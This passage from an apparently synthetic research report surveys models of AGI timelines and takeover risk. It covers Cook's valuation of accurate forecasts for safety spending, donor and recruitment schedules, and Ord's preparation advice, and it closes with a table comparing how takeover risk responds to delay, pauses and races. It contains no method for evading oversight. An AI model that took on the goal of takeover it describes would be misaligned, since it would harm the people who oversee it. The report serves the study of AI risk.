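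A later date can therefore lower the risk of takeover without making the overall outcome better. If the chance of takeover follows the running example, it is 45 percent for arrival in 1 year (2027), 19 percent in 9 years (2035) and 7 percent in 19 years (2045). Multiplying the chance of avoiding takeover by the table's last row gives a 12 percent chance of a very good future for 2027, 22 percent for 2035 and 15 percent for 2045. The researchers warn that on another day they might have reached a different ranking, so this is weak evidence that 2035 is best. The calculation does show that the latest date needn't be best when a model counts more than takeover risk.

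### How much a better forecast is worth

Knowing when AGI will arrive is valuable only if it changes what someone does. Cook (2022) estimates this value in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, which extends the model he built with Corlouer. He compares a funder whose median date for AGI is 2027 with one who accepts the median of 2039 on the forecasting site Metaculus at the time.

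Let $s_p$ be the best spending schedule for a funder with belief $p$, and $U_q(s)$ the expected success of schedule $s$ judged by the belief $q$. If the funder moves from $p$ to $q$, the gain from changing the schedule is

$$G = \frac{U_q(s_q)}{U_q(s_p)} - 1.$$

A funder who goes from near certainty in the later forecast to near certainty in the earlier one raises the discounted chance of success by about 40 percent, which might mean going from a 10 percent chance to 14 percent. Moving in the opposite direction raises it by about 20 percent. A likely reason for the difference is that money saved for 2039 does nothing if AGI arrives in 2027, while research finished too early still has some value later.

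Cook also finds that small changes of belief matter little, especially for someone near even odds. Moving from 40 to 60 percent confidence in the earlier forecast barely changes the best schedule, which is already a compromise between the two forecasts. The results use his guesses for the inputs, and he expects smaller gains from a version that allows for uncertainty in them. The two forecasts he chose still represent the disagreement fairly. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman researcher in 2027, and Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038.

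In the early model of a single donor to safety research, faster spending is also best when AGI's arrival is expected soon, though at lower rates than Cook and Corlouer recommend. If the median arrival date is a decade away, the best rate is 5 percent of capital a year for the first decade and 1 to 2 percent after that if AGI still hasn't come. With a median of 2050, spending peaks at about 3 percent a year. If the median is a century away, the donor should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1 percent a year.

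The same model can treat people as the resource, with recruitment in place of investment. If the field has 1 percent of the workers it needs, recruitment returns 20 percent a year and the median AGI arrival date is 2050, the model's optimal plan is to do nothing but recruit until 2050. Under that plan, there is an even chance that AGI arrives before the new recruits have done any safety research. The plan results from letting the field grow at 20 percent a year for decades without limit, which suggests that the model overvalues late work.

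Ord, who does not use a formal model, thinks it would be a mistake to pick whichever credible date is most convenient, or to wait for the uncertainty to clear, since it probably won't until arrival is close. He argues that governments, academics and civil society should put somewhat more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared then. He thinks specialists already do this, and may even be betting on an early date instead of insuring against it.

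He therefore also defends projects that take years to pay off, such as founding a research field or training students. AI governance was barely a field when he first heard of it about ten years ago, and it now has hundreds of practitioners. Averaging supports both halves of his advice, because early dates contribute most of the risk in the example with his distribution, but a project that takes ten years still has a more than 50% chance of finishing in time.

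### How each type of model responds to the date

The table lists the responses from this report's worked examples. Their sizes are only roughly comparable because the examples have different starting risks and definitions of catastrophe.

| Type of model | How the date enters | Response to more time |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (McAleese) | Calendar years before arrival | Risk falls 1 point a year |
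| Proportional decline (Bostrom) | Years before launch, including a pause | Risk falls from 50% to 30% in ten years if research removes 5% of it a year |
| Funded research with an S-curve (Cook and Corlouer) | Research stock at arrival | Risk falls by 16 to 59 points between 3 and 10 years |
| Spending with a risk floor (Jones) | Years of spending before the danger | Risk falls from 0.79% to 0.56% between 5 and 20 years |
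| Problem of unknown difficulty (Cotton-Barratt) | Logarithm of total work | Risk falls 2.6 points a year while work grows 20% a year |
| Waiting among other dangers (Binder) | Chosen launch date | Chance of survival rises from 50% to 92% over 64 years, then falls |
| Waiting while people die (Bostrom) | Chosen launch date | Expected lifespan rises from 700 to 774 years over 9 years, then falls |
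| Takeoff period (Gan) | Months of pause, and when they come | A 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk from 75% to 40%, but a pause after month 15.9 raises it |
| All technology at once (Trammell and Aschenbrenner) | Time spent at dangerous levels | Risk rises from 4.9% to 9.5% if progress is half as fast |
| Race with fixed effort (Armstrong and colleagues) | Only through the number of teams, their abilities and their enmity | Either direction: a 75% risk moves to between 50% and 88% |
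| Race that sets its own date (Gan's racing paper) | Result of the labs' choices of speed | A common rule lengthens takeoff from 18 to 69 months and lowers the risk from 75% to 6% |
| Rivals who can pause (Fudenberg and Koh) | Gap between capability and safety at the start | Risk falls from 39% to 36% if the firms race anyway, and from 78% to 13% if the extra time makes them pause |
| Race to deploy first (Tan) | Chance that the system is safe | Deployment is safer, but countries race for a slightly smaller prize |
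| Choice between strong and weak systems (Stafford and colleagues) | Risk of the strongest system | Can rise: cutting that risk from 25% to 16% raises the chance of disaster from 4% to 17% |
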